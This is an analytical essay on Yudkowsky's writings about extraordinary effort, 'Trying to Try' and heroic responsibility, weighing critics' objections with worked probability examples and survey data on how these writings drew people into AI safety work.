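| Isshokenmei | An all-out effort, as if one's life were at stake | The effort goes into methods the person already knows |
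| Extraordinary effort | Methods outside one's training and comfort | A person can think creatively, find nothing good and stop |
| Doing the impossible | A solution that works | It can still fail, and it costs the most |

The Japanese word *isshokenmei* once meant the loyalty a samurai gave in return for his position, and a parent might now use it to tell a child to try hard before an exam. *Make an Extraordinary Effort* explains the limits of trying hard. Almost anyone can muster the willpower to lift more than usual for thirty seconds, but nobody can lift a truck that way. Someone who needs to lift a truck has to do something that they didn't learn at school and that other people may not understand.

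Yudkowsky's own examples concern AI. People told him that work on Friendly AI was futile because big companies or armies would build the first powerful systems. He was astonished that they stopped there, because if he had believed this, he would have tried to change the outcome. Others advised him to get a doctorate and publish ordinary papers so that scientists and investors would listen. He estimated that this would take at least ten years, and preferred to plan for a small, privately funded group working outside the usual institutions. Large companies did go on to build the most capable systems, so the people who had called the work futile made the better forecast. They may still have been wrong to give up, because others might have been able to influence how those companies built the systems.

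The highest level is meant for people who would otherwise stop once they had made an effort, even with the task unfinished. Someone might leave their comfort zone, brainstorm for five minutes by the clock, reject all the ideas and stop with a clear conscience, having met the standard for an extraordinary effort. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction a week earlier in "Trying to Try", between setting out to make an effort and setting out to win. Here his answer to every excuse is "Shut up and do the impossible!"

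When Yudkowsky says outright that Friendly AI is impossible, he also means that no ordinary effort will be enough, so people should distrust any proposal that seems to need only that. This is a fair warning about clever shortcuts, but it can't replace an argument against a particular proposal. Yudkowsky admits that describing the flaws in each one would be a long story, and that people may as well take an easy solution if one really exists.

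### The "awful tension"

Someone working at the highest level has to intend to solve the problem while keeping every reason they might fail in full view and not raising their estimate of success even slightly. Yudkowsky says this creates an "awful tension" that people try to escape. Some grab the first solution they find, even a bad one. Others persuade themselves that they are bound to win, or settle for the comfort of having tried. He wants the reasons for failure kept in view because a real solution has to overcome them, and anyone who forgets them will accept a false one.

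A person may not be able to do all this consistently. Yudkowsky writes that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard, but anyone whose honest estimate of success is 2% believes they will probably fail. He partly avoids the problem by describing someone who is certain of neither success nor failure, though a person with a 2% chance fits that description too. The advice makes more sense if the estimate helps a person decide whether to start and when to stop, while the intention sets the standard for calling the work finished. An engineer can think that a bridge design has a 2% chance of passing its tests and still refuse to call it safe until it passes.

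Yudkowsky may also be wrong to forbid optimism. *On Really Trying*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, collects cases of people who solved a problem after coming to believe it had a solution. George Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley, copied two famous unsolved problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking they were homework. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, had convinced himself that strangers could not communicate securely over an open channel, but he returned to the problem after hearing that Ralph Merkle was working on it. Bill Atkinson worked out how to make windows overlap on an Apple computer because he thought he had seen it done at Xerox, though nobody there had managed it.

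In some of these stories, people learned something true, either that somebody had made progress or that an answer existed. That should raise anyone's estimate of their chances, and Yudkowsky has no objection to better evidence. Atkinson's story does challenge his view, because Atkinson's belief was false and still helped him. But all these people succeeded, and nobody collects stories about programmers who wrongly believed something was possible and wasted a year on it, so the cases can't show whether false confidence helps on average. Psychologists' experiments on expectation and effort are a better test.

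### Five role-playing games

Yudkowsky illustrates the highest level with five role-playing games in which he had to talk the other player into making a concession. Onlookers found it hard to believe that anyone could do this. He won the first three games, lost the last two, and has kept his method secret.

If his report is accurate, even this small record refutes the strongest form of the onlookers' doubt. If he had only a 1% chance of winning each game, the probability of winning three or more out of five would be about one in 100,000. People's inability to imagine an argument that would persuade them does not show that no such argument exists.

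The games can't establish much else. With three wins in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The other players were volunteers, and Yudkowsky decided when to stop. Because the method is secret, nobody can repeat it or tell whether his attitude had anything to do with the result. Nobody played the same games with a more ordinary attitude for comparison. Yudkowsky also admits that the task had never seemed impossible to him, which makes it an odd example of doing something one thought impossible. He could also play again after losing, whereas he believed that humanity might get no second attempt with a powerful AI.

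### The people who tried and failed

A larger problem with almost every argument for persistence is that the evidence comes mostly from people who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a different problem with a 2% chance of success. About 20 will succeed. All 1,000 can truthfully say they kept going when others told them to stop, but few people will ask the ones who failed. Hamming was unusually frank about this. He thought the struggle to do first-class work was worthwhile, but he called his evidence "a biased sample" because he had never dared to ask people who hadn't done great work how they felt.

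Remmelt lists some of the missing failures. One is the mathematician David Hilbert's programme to put mathematics on secure foundations. Hilbert spent about thirty years on it and declared, "We must know. We will know!" By then Kurt Gödel had found his first incompleteness theorem, which showed that a central part of the programme could not succeed, however determined Hilbert was.

Remmelt then applies the point to AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that after "a year or five" of study, a problem may seem less impossible. In 2022 he wrote that people were not on course to solve alignment in time. The two statements are consistent, since he added that he was not claiming alignment was impossible in principle. But fourteen years is much longer than five, and long study without a solution should count as some evidence against finding one. Remmelt wants researchers to define "control", "general AI"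 and "staying safe" precisely and then look for a contradiction between them. Under this proposal, funders would spend a few million dollars finding out whether a solution can exist before putting hundreds of millions more into finding one. Such a cheap check is a good idea even though Remmelt's stronger claim, that no method can control such an AI, remains unproved. Remmelt leaves out the formal reasoning for that claim.

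### The missing probability

An estimate of the odds would make such a check easier to plan, but Yudkowsky declines to give one. When asked how likely he was to build a Friendly AI, or how likely humanity was to survive, he answered that he didn't know how to put a number on it. He said the chance depended heavily on his own choices and on things he had not thought of, so any figure would be wildly unstable. Four days earlier, he had told readers who could not picture a disaster that they weren't ready to argue about probabilities.

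His uncertainty was reasonable, but deciding whether to try still requires an estimate of the odds. If success would be worth 1,000 times what the person gives up to attempt it, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance is above one in 1,000. Anyone who goes ahead is acting as if the chance is at least that high. A range is often enough to decide. If the plausible values run from 1% to 10%, the attempt is clearly worthwhile, and if they run from one in a million to 1%, the person should find out more before giving up a career. The odds depend on the person's own choices, but the person can estimate them separately for each plan.

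### When to stop

Yudkowsky says that people should learn when to lose hope, but he doesn't explain how. To see how much this matters, suppose that one year of study has a 10% chance of revealing a path to a solution. If a path appears, ten more years of work have a 20% chance of success. If none appears, further work is useless.

Someone who stops when no path appears will always spend the first year, and has a 10% chance of spending ten more:

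Expected years = 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2

Chance of success = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

Someone who commits to all 11 years in advance has the same 2% chance of success, but works five and a half times as long as someone willing to stop early would on average. With 110 years of work available, a field could expect to make 55 attempts that can stop early, or 10 that each run the full 11 years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 67% with 55 attempts and 18% with 10.

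A supporter of the essays could reply that people who plan to stop won't try as hard. That may be true, but the 11-year commitment would have to raise the chance of finding a path from 10% to 55% to match the flexible plan's years of work per success.

More realistically, a second year of study might still reveal something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a path exists, and that each year of study has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first year then has a 10% chance of revealing a path, as before, but each year without a discovery makes it less likely that a path exists. The last column below is the expected amount of work from one more year of study, including the ten years of work that follow if it reveals a path, divided by the chance of success that year adds.

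| Year of study | Chance that this year reveals a path | Expected years of work per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 140 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 220 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 380 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 700 |

So how much of "a year or five" is justified depends on the value of a solution. If a solution is worth 150 years of one person's work, they should stop after two years without a path, but if it's worth 1,000, the fifth year is still justified. People can't measure the value of real problems this precisely, but they can decide in advance when to review the project and what they would need to have found by then. Between reviews, they can work with all the determination Yudkowsky asks for.

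One reply to Raemon's question about impossible problems suggests the simpler test of whether persistence improves the odds. The commenter was sure they could learn the mandolin by practising every day, but did not think any amount of daily work would reliably produce a full-time income from directing feature films.

The example also shows that Yudkowsky's account of the vicious cycle is a good argument for a year of serious study, but doesn't support a promise to continue regardless of what the person learns in that year. Giving up on the first day takes no effort but leaves no chance of success. A year of serious study gives the person a real chance, and they can still leave afterward.

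### Yudkowsky's own warnings

All three essays contain warnings, some of them blunt. Yudkowsky says that most people should stick to the possible, and that it would be ridiculous never to give up. He compares the decision to a poker game in which exceptional talent only gets a person a seat, and the chips are the years of their life. He says anyone who can't bear to lose those years should do something else. He adds that there are easier ways to win admiration, and that making more effort than a task needs isn't heroic.

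He reports that he lost the last two role-playing games despite a desperate effort, which "wrecked" him for that day and the next. He stopped playing because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

These warnings answer the charge that Yudkowsky told everyone to attempt the impossible, but they are less useful to a reader deciding whether to try. He gives no way to check for exceptional talent, and overconfident people are the most likely to think they have it. He also makes an exception for anyone who fears something worse than a wasted life. A reader who has just accepted the argument of *Beyond the Reach of God* fears human extinction, so the exception seems to apply to them, whatever their abilities. He should have added the condition that the person has some realistic chance of helping.

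Attempting the impossible can also endanger other people. Someone who strains to lift a heavy weight may tear a muscle, but someone who tries a creative way to move a truck could blow it up and kill bystanders. Yudkowsky contrasts a businessperson who works desperately to avoid bankruptcy with one who goes to extraordinary lengths to hide an embezzlement. He also recalls a childhood friend of his brother's who wanted to change the rules of a game because ordinary rules were boring. Yudkowsky told the friend to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason.

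That advice is sensible for a board game, but it restrains people much less when they believe humanity's survival depends on them, because there then seems to be an overwhelming reason to break almost any rule. The poker comparison doesn't help either, because the bystanders near the truck never agreed to play.

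## The argument against excusing failure in advance

Yudkowsky explained why he distrusts people who promise only to do their best in *Trying to Try*, a week before he told readers to "shut up and do the impossible". The essay begins with a line from the Star Wars films, in which the Jedi teacher Yoda tells his pupil Luke Skywalker, "Do, or do not. There is no try." Yudkowsky had once considered this stupid, since nobody can succeed just by choosing to, and no plan is certain to work. He later decided that Yoda had noticed a mistake in how people set goals.

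### Flipping a switch

Someone who says "I'm going to flip that switch" means that they will find a plan likely to flip it, and then carry it out. They know the plan could fail, but their goal is a flipped switch, not a 97.2% probability of one. In ordinary speech, "I'm going to try to flip that switch" means almost the same thing, with an admission that it might not work. Yudkowsky doesn't object to that usage, but he worries about people who make trying itself their goal. They only want a plan that might flip the switch, so they meet their goal as soon as they have one, even if the switch is never flipped.

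A perfectly rational agent would make the same choice whether it wanted the switch flipped or wanted the plan most likely to flip it. Yudkowsky thinks people are different because they can easily believe that they have maximised their chances, but find it much harder to convince themselves that they will win. If people want only to try their hardest, he writes, "almost any effort will serve" to convince them that they have done so.

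People usually deceive themselves when they decide which plans to consider. Doing their best then means choosing the plan most likely to succeed among those they are willing to think about. In Yudkowsky's example, someone wants to try to make a million dollars and has one dollar left after buying lunch. If they consider only plans that cost a dollar, a lottery ticket may well be the best option, and they can truthfully say that they made the most of the resources available. Spending ten years building a company would give them a much better chance, but they weren't willing to consider it.

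Yudkowsky therefore recommends a different question, which he takes from a fantasy novel by Steven Brust. One character has asked what he could do about the great events around him and found that he could do nothing. Another tells him that he should have asked what needs to be done. Asking this means starting from the problem, which may require three times a person's life savings, rather than from the money in their pocket minus the cost of their usual lunch.

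The second question is a good way to find plans that someone left out because they were inconvenient. The person still has to decide whether to carry one out, since the result may not be worth three times their life savings, or somebody else may be better placed to pay. In *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the Secular Solstice gatherings, the speaker admires people who think "I'm going to do something about that", but wants to ask first whether anybody has to.

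The essay ends, "Win, or fail. There is no best." This works for a goal like flipping a switch, which either happens or doesn't, but it suits many other goals badly. Suppose 100 people each lower the probability of a disaster by 0.01 percentage points, together lowering it from 10% to 9%. If the disaster happens, all of them have failed, and if it doesn't, it probably wouldn't have happened anyway. None of them will find out whether they won, so they have to judge their work by how much it should have reduced the risk. That is close to the standard Yudkowsky distrusts, and he is right that people can easily flatter themselves when they apply it. Asking a critical outsider to check the plan would protect them from this better than resolving to win.

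### The hero who walked away

*Use the Try Harder, Luke*, published the next day, is a comic dialogue about the same scene. In the film, Luke tries to lift his sunken spaceship out of a swamp with the Force, a power that lets Jedi move objects with their minds. The ship begins to rise, then sinks again. Luke says it's too big and walks away.

Yudkowsky invents an argument on the set between Mark Hamill, who plays Luke, and George Lucas, who created the films. Hamill can't believe that his character would stop there. The ship has already started to move, which shows that the task is feasible, and a teacher with 800 years of experience has just told Luke that he can do it. If he leaves the ship in the swamp, he'll spend the rest of his life on the planet. Hamill wants the film to cut to "one month later", with Luke making his thousandth attempt. When Lucas refuses, Hamill asks for a night,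 and finally for five minutes. Lucas replies that the audience won't notice anything odd, because real people wouldn't keep trying for five minutes even to save humanity. (At least one reader took the conversation for a real one.)

The line is satire, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence for it. The participants in Raemon's physics workshops worked for an hour before calling a puzzle impossible. Still, five minutes is so short that anyone can check the claim on their own problems, and rationalist workshops later taught five-minute timers as an exercise.

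Some commenters thought Luke had behaved sensibly. One imagined him wading into the swamp and trying to lift the ship with his arms. With the water's help he might raise one end a little, but he would soon conclude that he couldn't lift the whole ship and that trying harder might injure his back. He would be right even if the best weightlifting coach in the galaxy disagreed. The comparison shows that a little progress on a task isn't always evidence that a person can finish it. It is less convincing as a reason to reject Yoda's advice, because a coach with centuries of experience usually knows more than a beginner about what a beginner can learn.

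Another commenter replied with a parable about an alien who wants to reach the stars in a machine that gets 10% faster every second. Starting from 10 km/h, it would pass the speed of light in a little over three minutes. A friend suggests first working out a theory of energy and motion to see whether such a machine is possible. The alien refuses, because that would mean admitting the possibility of defeat, and he might then give up too early. Someone who thinks every doubt is an excuse can't learn from correct doubts. Yudkowsky's essay the following week avoids this mistake by telling readers to keep every reason for failure in view, but the dialogue about Luke contains no such advice.

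### From effort to responsibility

Yudkowsky extended the idea in his online serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry has grown up reading science. Chapter 75 names the idea "heroic responsibility". That chapter was out by 9 September 2011, when *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9* (2011) listed chapter 77 as the latest.

In the chapters before it, Harry's friend Hermione Granger leads a group of girls who fight the school's bullies. Harry steps in to protect her, and an older pupil calls the lengths he goes to "ridiculous and frankly insane" (dialogue compiled for voice actors by the HPMOR Podcast, 2012). Afterwards Hermione tells Harry that she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall and letting her deal with it.

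Harry answers that this is only what someone playing the part of a responsible girl would do. Under heroic responsibility, he says, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". Hermione remains responsible for what happens after she tells McGonagall. Harry also says that following the school rules, having someone else in charge, and even trying one's best are not excuses. Hermione's job isn't finished until she has done whatever it takes to protect the other girls for good.

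*Trying to Try* had attacked only the last of these excuses, a person's claim to have done their best. Harry also rejects the excuse that something was another person's duty, so a person can be at fault even for something that somebody else had promised to do. The same chapter contains a Latin verse by Godric Gryffindor, one of the school's founders, which says that the rescuer has no rescuer and the defender no lord, and ends "nihil supernum" (nothing above). *Beyond the Reach of God* makes the same argument. If nothing guarantees that McGonagall will succeed, telling her can't guarantee that the girls are safe.

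Readers disagreed about whether Harry speaks for Yudkowsky. One LessWrong commenter recalled him saying that he vouches only for the novel's statements about science and rationality and for those of Gryffindor. But Yudkowsky has used the idea to explain his own behaviour. In a LessWrong comment he wrote that his partner, who suffered from winter depression, was spending the season in Chile. He was also waiting for 25 LED bulbs of 15 watts each to aim at her ceiling as an artificial sky, with about six times the power of the 60-watt lightboxes that hadn't worked well enough for her. He doubted that he would have done either thing without his "strange concept of responsibility", and he described a very wealthy person with the same condition who had never built stronger lights. In the thread under Swimmer963's essay, he supposed that part of that person's brain "thought they'd done enough" after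 trying the standard lightboxes.

This is the most persuasive example of heroic responsibility in the discussion, because the plan was cheap, broke no rules and didn't override anyone who knew better. Yudkowsky hadn't yet tested the lights when he wrote the comment, so it doesn't show that the extra effort worked. Another commenter reported that painting a ceiling pale blue, as a sleep researcher had suggested, had more or less cured the problem.

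### A nurse's question

Yudkowsky's comment appeared under "A Discussion of Heroic Responsibility", an essay by a nurse who writes as Swimmer963. She had made the idea part of her own values and wanted to know what it would mean in a hospital, where many people share the care of each patient.

She quotes a description of hospital work by the blogger Scott Alexander, then a newly qualified doctor. He sees an odd test result and asks a specialist, who recommends a scan without knowing how it is done. The technician who runs the scan only vaguely knows why it was ordered. A second specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse who knows none of this gives it to the patient. The patient gets better. Alexander concluded that the best he could hope for was to be a very well-functioning gear in a vast machine.

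Swimmer963 predicted that if ordinary staff adopted heroic responsibility, they would get in each other's way and 99% of them would quit within a year. She considered her colleagues competent and caring and thought they would hear the idea as an insult, so she decided not to tell them about it. This bothered her, because she doesn't think of herself as special and is wary of advice that only special people can use.

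One of Swimmer963's cases shows why the idea is hard to apply. A 600-pound patient was in heart failure, and fluid was backing up into his lungs. The drugs that remove fluid were no longer helping, and higher doses could have destroyed his kidneys or his hearing. Normally the team would have put him on a ventilator around the third day, but for him that would probably have meant six months in hospital. The doctor therefore wanted to wait as long as possible, and Swimmer963 didn't think she and the doctor disagreed much. Nobody was neglecting the patient or using a rule as an excuse, so telling the nurse that the outcome was her fault would not have helped her choose between ventilating him and waiting, which were both bad options.

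In the discussion, one contributor distinguished goals that someone has to achieve only once, such as inventing a technology, from caring for patients, which nurses have to do every day. The contributor doubted that anyone could be heroic about patient care without leaving nursing to work on root causes. Swimmer963 herself expected to leave the profession. The distinction fits the origin of the idea, since Yudkowsky had been thinking about a single problem that almost nobody else was working on, whereas a hospital already has people whose job is to notice mistakes.

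Another commenter worried about hospitals that depend on heroics. If exceptional staff keep rescuing a badly run ward, the managers may never notice the problem. On this view, a good system works quietly, without needing heroes.

### The reply from decision theory

Defenders of heroic responsibility answered that these critics had confused responsibility with doing everything oneself. In their view, Harry is recommending ordinary decision theory, in which people choose the action with the best expected result. Institutions and experienced colleagues are useful resources, so trusting them is often the best action. One defender wrote that if interrupting the hospital's routine would do more harm than good on average, a heroically responsible person has to keep quiet and watch other people make terrible mistakes.

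An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A nurse thinks a doctor has ordered the wrong treatment, and she knows from experience that she is right in 30% of such disagreements. If she overrides the doctor, the patient gains 10 units of health when she is right and loses 5 when she is wrong. She could also ask the doctor to explain. The delay loses the patient half a unit, but asking changes the doctor's mind 80% of the time when she is right and never when she is wrong.

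| Action | Expected gain if she is right 30% of the time | If she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the doctor | 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.7 |
| Override the doctor | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |

Asking is better than overriding unless the nurse is right more than about 64% of the time. Saying nothing is never the best choice here, and this part of the calculation supports Harry. A nurse who thinks the decision belongs to the doctor may stay silent when a simple question would help the patient.

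One critic proposed a similar plan, in which Harry would tell McGonagall, watch what happened, and go further if the bullying continued. A defender called this an excellent example of heroic responsibility. The critic objected that Harry's speech would not lead most people to that plan, because someone who hears that they have to get the job done, with no excuses, will usually think they have to do it themselves. The critic preferred subsidiarity, the principle that the people best placed to solve a problem should act first, and that others should support them and take over only if they can't manage.

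The critic also thought that Harry had misdiagnosed Hermione. She already cared about the victims and felt responsible for them, but it hadn't occurred to her that the teachers might fail, although she had seen Professor Snape get away with a great deal. If that is right, people like her need to learn how to recognise a failing institution, and telling them that everything is their fault doesn't teach them that.

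The reply from decision theory therefore answers most of the nurse's objections to the idea, but it doesn't justify the word "fault", which none of the calculations in the table use. One defender justified the word on psychological grounds instead, arguing that many people think harder about a problem if they hear that any failure will be their fault. That may be true of some people, but the critic, who has an anxiety disorder, had already pointed out that people with such disorders struggle not to blame themselves for events outside their control and can't use advice that tells them to blame themselves more. The defender agreed that self-blame is the wrong approach for them.

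### Whether the blame adds up

Harry's speech depends on inferring "the outcome is my fault" from "my choice affects the outcome". This inference fails when several people contribute to the outcome, though it seems natural when one person acts alone.

Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the correct dose of a drug. The pharmacist fills the prescription and the nurse gives the drug, both without checking the dose, and the patient is badly hurt. If any one of the three had done their job, the patient would have been fine. If being able to prevent the injury makes a person wholly to blame for it, then the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse are each 100% to blame, and the blame for one injury adds up to 300%.

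In other cases the total is zero. Suppose an operation needs both blood and a working ventilator. One worker forgets the blood, another forgets to repair the ventilator, and the patient dies. Either mistake alone would have killed the patient, so each worker can truthfully say that their own mistake made no difference, but nobody would conclude that neither was at fault.

One way to make the shares add up is a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, which also works for losses. If the mistakes happened one at a time, each person's share would be the fraction of all possible orders in which their mistake is the one that turns safety into disaster. With the wrong dose, only the last of the three mistakes does so, and each comes last in a third of the orders, so each person gets a third. With the operation, the first mistake is enough,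 so each worker gets half. But these shares measure causes, not guilt. The doctor who made the first error may deserve more blame than the pharmacist who missed it, or less, if the pharmacist's whole job was to catch such errors.

Blame that totals more than 100% isn't a contradiction in itself, since two people who plan a murder together are both fully guilty. But both murderers knew what they were doing and chose it. Under Harry's rule, blame doesn't depend on what a person knew, what else they could have done or what they had agreed to do, which are the usual reasons for calling someone guilty. Courts also limit the total when they hold several wrongdoers liable for the same injury. They may let the victim claim the full amount from any one of them, but the victim can't collect it more than once.

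Counting the same result several times can also lead people to bad decisions. Suppose that preventing some harm is worth 100, and that it takes three people, who must each spend 40. Each thinks, "If the other two contribute, my 40 will produce a benefit of 100." All three contribute, and together they spend 120 to gain 100. If they had met beforehand and compared the total cost with the total benefit, they would have decided not to prevent the harm. Once two of them have paid, though, the third should pay too, because another 40 will then produce the full benefit of 100. The third person is right to consider the difference their own contribution makes, but the group can't use that reasoning to judge whether the whole project is worthwhile.

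Some readers have tried to keep Harry's advice and drop the blame. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* quotes a reply from a Reddit thread about the chapter, a thread Yudkowsky had endorsed for its replies. According to this reply, it doesn't matter whose fault something is, and responsibility "refers to what you are willing to do about it". This avoids the problem with the totals, because three people can all be willing to act without using up one another's willingness. It is a better idea than the one in Harry's speech, but a reader who hears "it's always your fault" could easily take him at his word. The podcaster admired the ideal but concluded that only gods could live up to it.

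### Responsibility and control

In *Against responsibility* (2017), Hoffman argues that a person who feels responsible for everything may also try to control everything. He is writing about effective altruists, whose movement looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. He doesn't discuss Harry's speech, but he attacks the same premise, that each person is responsible for everything that happens, and calls it "massive double-counting".

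Hoffman begins with how people spend their own money. If a cup of coffee costs as much as a day's food for a poor family, someone who feels responsible for that family may decide that the money was never really theirs. Other people also spend money badly. In his example, Alice gives to a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives to one that prevents malaria. Anyone who wants the best result would prefer Bob to have Alice's money. If Bob believes he is responsible for how all the money gets used, he has no principled reason to leave Alice hers, and respecting her choices becomes a personal indulgence.

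Bob's plan then has two steps, gaining control and using it for everyone's good. Hoffman points out that people with very different second steps will want the same first step, so they will all compete with Bob, and he will look just like them from outside. He will be tempted to withhold information from people who might use it differently, though well-meaning people would have made better decisions with it. So he may affect the world mainly through the methods he uses to gain control, and never reach the second step. Hoffman also describes people who respond in the opposite way and become so anxious about the consequences of every act that they wait for someone else to tell them what to do.

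The weak point is the claim that people who take responsibility for something try to control it. Parents are responsible for their children's education and still send them to school, and the nurse in the table usually does best by asking the doctor. Hoffman says only that people around him seek such control in practice, and he allows that many effective altruists do good work for good reasons. His main example is GiveWell, which recommends charities. He criticises its impact page for counting the money it has directed and the visits to its website without estimating what donors would otherwise have done. But he adds in a footnote that another GiveWell report examined this and found that about half the money would have gone to other charities.

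His argument is stronger where people can't easily check each other's judgement. One LessWrong commenter noted that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. A few people with good values but mistaken beliefs could do the same, and critics have since raised this worry about the companies racing to build advanced AI.

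A defender in that discussion asked what could replace individual judgement, since even a person who decides always to follow a rule has used their own judgement to choose it. That is true, but choosing a rule in advance is different from deciding each case as it comes. A nurse who has promised not to change a prescription without asking gives up the chance to correct a few errors on her own, but the doctor and the pharmacist know what she will do and can plan the patient's care around it.

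## The view that the essays built dedication to AI safety

People who admire the essays think that career prospects in AI safety were so poor in 2008 that anyone who wanted pay or prestige would have picked a different problem. In their view, the field needed people who would keep working after being told the problem was impossible, and Yudkowsky's writing reached them.

In Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

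Supporters of this view don't have to show that the essays changed most readers. In "Make an Extraordinary Effort", Yudkowsky says he would never rely on even 10% of people being willing to think outside their comfort zone. He says humanity's survival depends only on whether it can "put forth a few people" who do things that are at least a little extraordinary. The entrepreneur Ben Casnocha copied this passage onto his blog in October 2008.

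Nate Soares, a software engineer who later led MIRI, made the argument with numbers in *On saving the world* (2014), writing that if one person has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world, "there had better be a million people trying". If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the million succeeds is about 63%. If all but 10,000 people give up because their own odds are hopeless, that chance falls to about 1%, even though everyone who gave up judged their own odds correctly.

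This is a good reason to encourage people whose individual prospects look poor, provided that failed attempts do no harm and that the attempts differ. If everyone makes the same mistake, adding more people doesn't make success more likely.

### What researchers say about their own careers

According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings and his Harry Potter novel helped shape their decision to join the field. Soares has given one of the most detailed accounts. At fourteen, he was appalled to learn at school how the US government works, and he decided to save the world. He expected to fail, but he had already learned from the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth* not to be put off by impossibility. He spent most of the next decade trying to design a better social system while he studied economics, attempted three startups and took a job at Google.

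Soares found Yudkowsky's posts while doing research for his own website about clear thinking. He recognised another writer who was patiently explaining background ideas so that readers wouldn't reject the main one. When he reached the argument about AI, he realised that he had never asked whether better government was the most important problem. He spent many months checking the argument and tried to correct for having heard it from Yudkowsky first. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. In June 2015 he announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* that he had taken over as MIRI's executive director, and HBG Academic's *Nate Soares*, a publisher's biography, describes him as its president.

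The writing clearly mattered to Soares's career, but his story fits poorly with the view that it built his dedication. He says his passion was "merely redirected". He already had the attitude that the essays on effort recommend, but he had been missing the argument about AI.

Neel Nanda, who went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, read LessWrong and the novel when he was young. He has said in an interview that the novel holds a very special place in his heart. He had been planning a career in finance, and he also credits his university's effective altruism society as an influence. Sonia Joseph, later an AI researcher, first read the novel at 14 and read it four times in her teens. *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes how she then searched for Yudkowsky's other writing and found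 his arguments about AI. The novel seems to have stayed with both of them more than any particular essay on effort.

Another reader, a second-year doctoral student researching molecules, had finished Yudkowsky's posts but felt unready to work on AI safety without years of study. The student then recalled his point that people rarely make a serious effort even when everything may be at stake, opened a 29-page paper on open problems in AI safety, and chose one to work on. After about twenty minutes, the student had an idea, assumed it was flawed, and tried to disprove it with experiments. The student later won a summer internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

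Even in this case, the essays were one cause among several. The student also credits other people, including Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking and motivation. When the student described these preparations to her, she asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" The student thought this question had changed the course of their career.

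Other readers accepted the argument about AI but didn't act on it for a while. One effective altruist read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and could see how a badly designed AI might end everything. But this reader was already committed to global health, didn't understand how MIRI's work would help, and felt out of place among "California tech guys".

The call to effort has also moved people who applied it to things other than AI safety. In *How to actually succeed*, Arel (2022) was "quite floored" by "Trying to Try" and resolved to take a planned "Hybrid Market" more seriously. Arel had noticed a habit of skipping to the easy tasks at the end of a to-do list because the first task was the most likely to fail. Casnocha took "Make an Extraordinary Effort" mainly as advice to hold oneself to a high standard. A reader can therefore follow the advice about effort without taking up AI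 safety, just as someone can accept the argument about AI without feeling a need to act.

### What the surveys show

The most useful survey comes from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it surveyed 217 people in autumn 2020, most of whom were involved or interested in improving the long-term future. Participation was by invitation, and the organisers mainly chose people they expected to do a lot of good in their careers.

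Respondents rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points and added them up. Yudkowsky's works ranked in the top group on several measures, alongside the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR ranked there slightly less consistently. No item got more than 10% of the points, and respondents rated rationalist items negatively more often than other items.

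These results are good evidence that people in the field value Yudkowsky's writing, but they can't show how much the essays on effort contributed to that, because respondents rated his works as a whole. Someone who learned about existential risk from him and disliked being told to do the impossible could still have given him a high score.

Open Philanthropy also asked an open-ended question about what had most increased each person's expected impact compared with peers of similar ability and background. At least half of the 867 answers had no clear connection with effective altruism or related ideas. People mentioned "inherent altruism" and "my mom", for example. Many of them seem to have been motivated before they found a cause.

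Open Philanthropy also reports that 36% of respondents first encountered these ideas at least partly through someone they knew. The median respondent was 20 years old at the time, and the median year was 2015. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel were somewhat more common starting points for respondents than for effective altruists in general.

Newer figures for effective altruists in general come from the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, gives a sample of roughly 1,850 for its questions about causes. Its questions about how people got involved show how far LessWrong's share has fallen:

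| Source of first contact with effective altruism | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 39.1% | Under 10% |
| 80,000 Hours | About 3–5% | 15.8% |
| Personal contact | About 15% | 17.9% |

About 20% of respondents in 2024 said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved, down from 44.1% ten years earlier. The movement grew a lot in those years, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. Only about five of the 111 people who said which book had introduced them named the novel, though others mentioned it under LessWrong. Most effective altruists don't work on AI safety, so these figures are better evidence of LessWrong's decline as a way into the wider movement than of how safety researchers choose their careers.

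### Five-minute timers and resolve cycles

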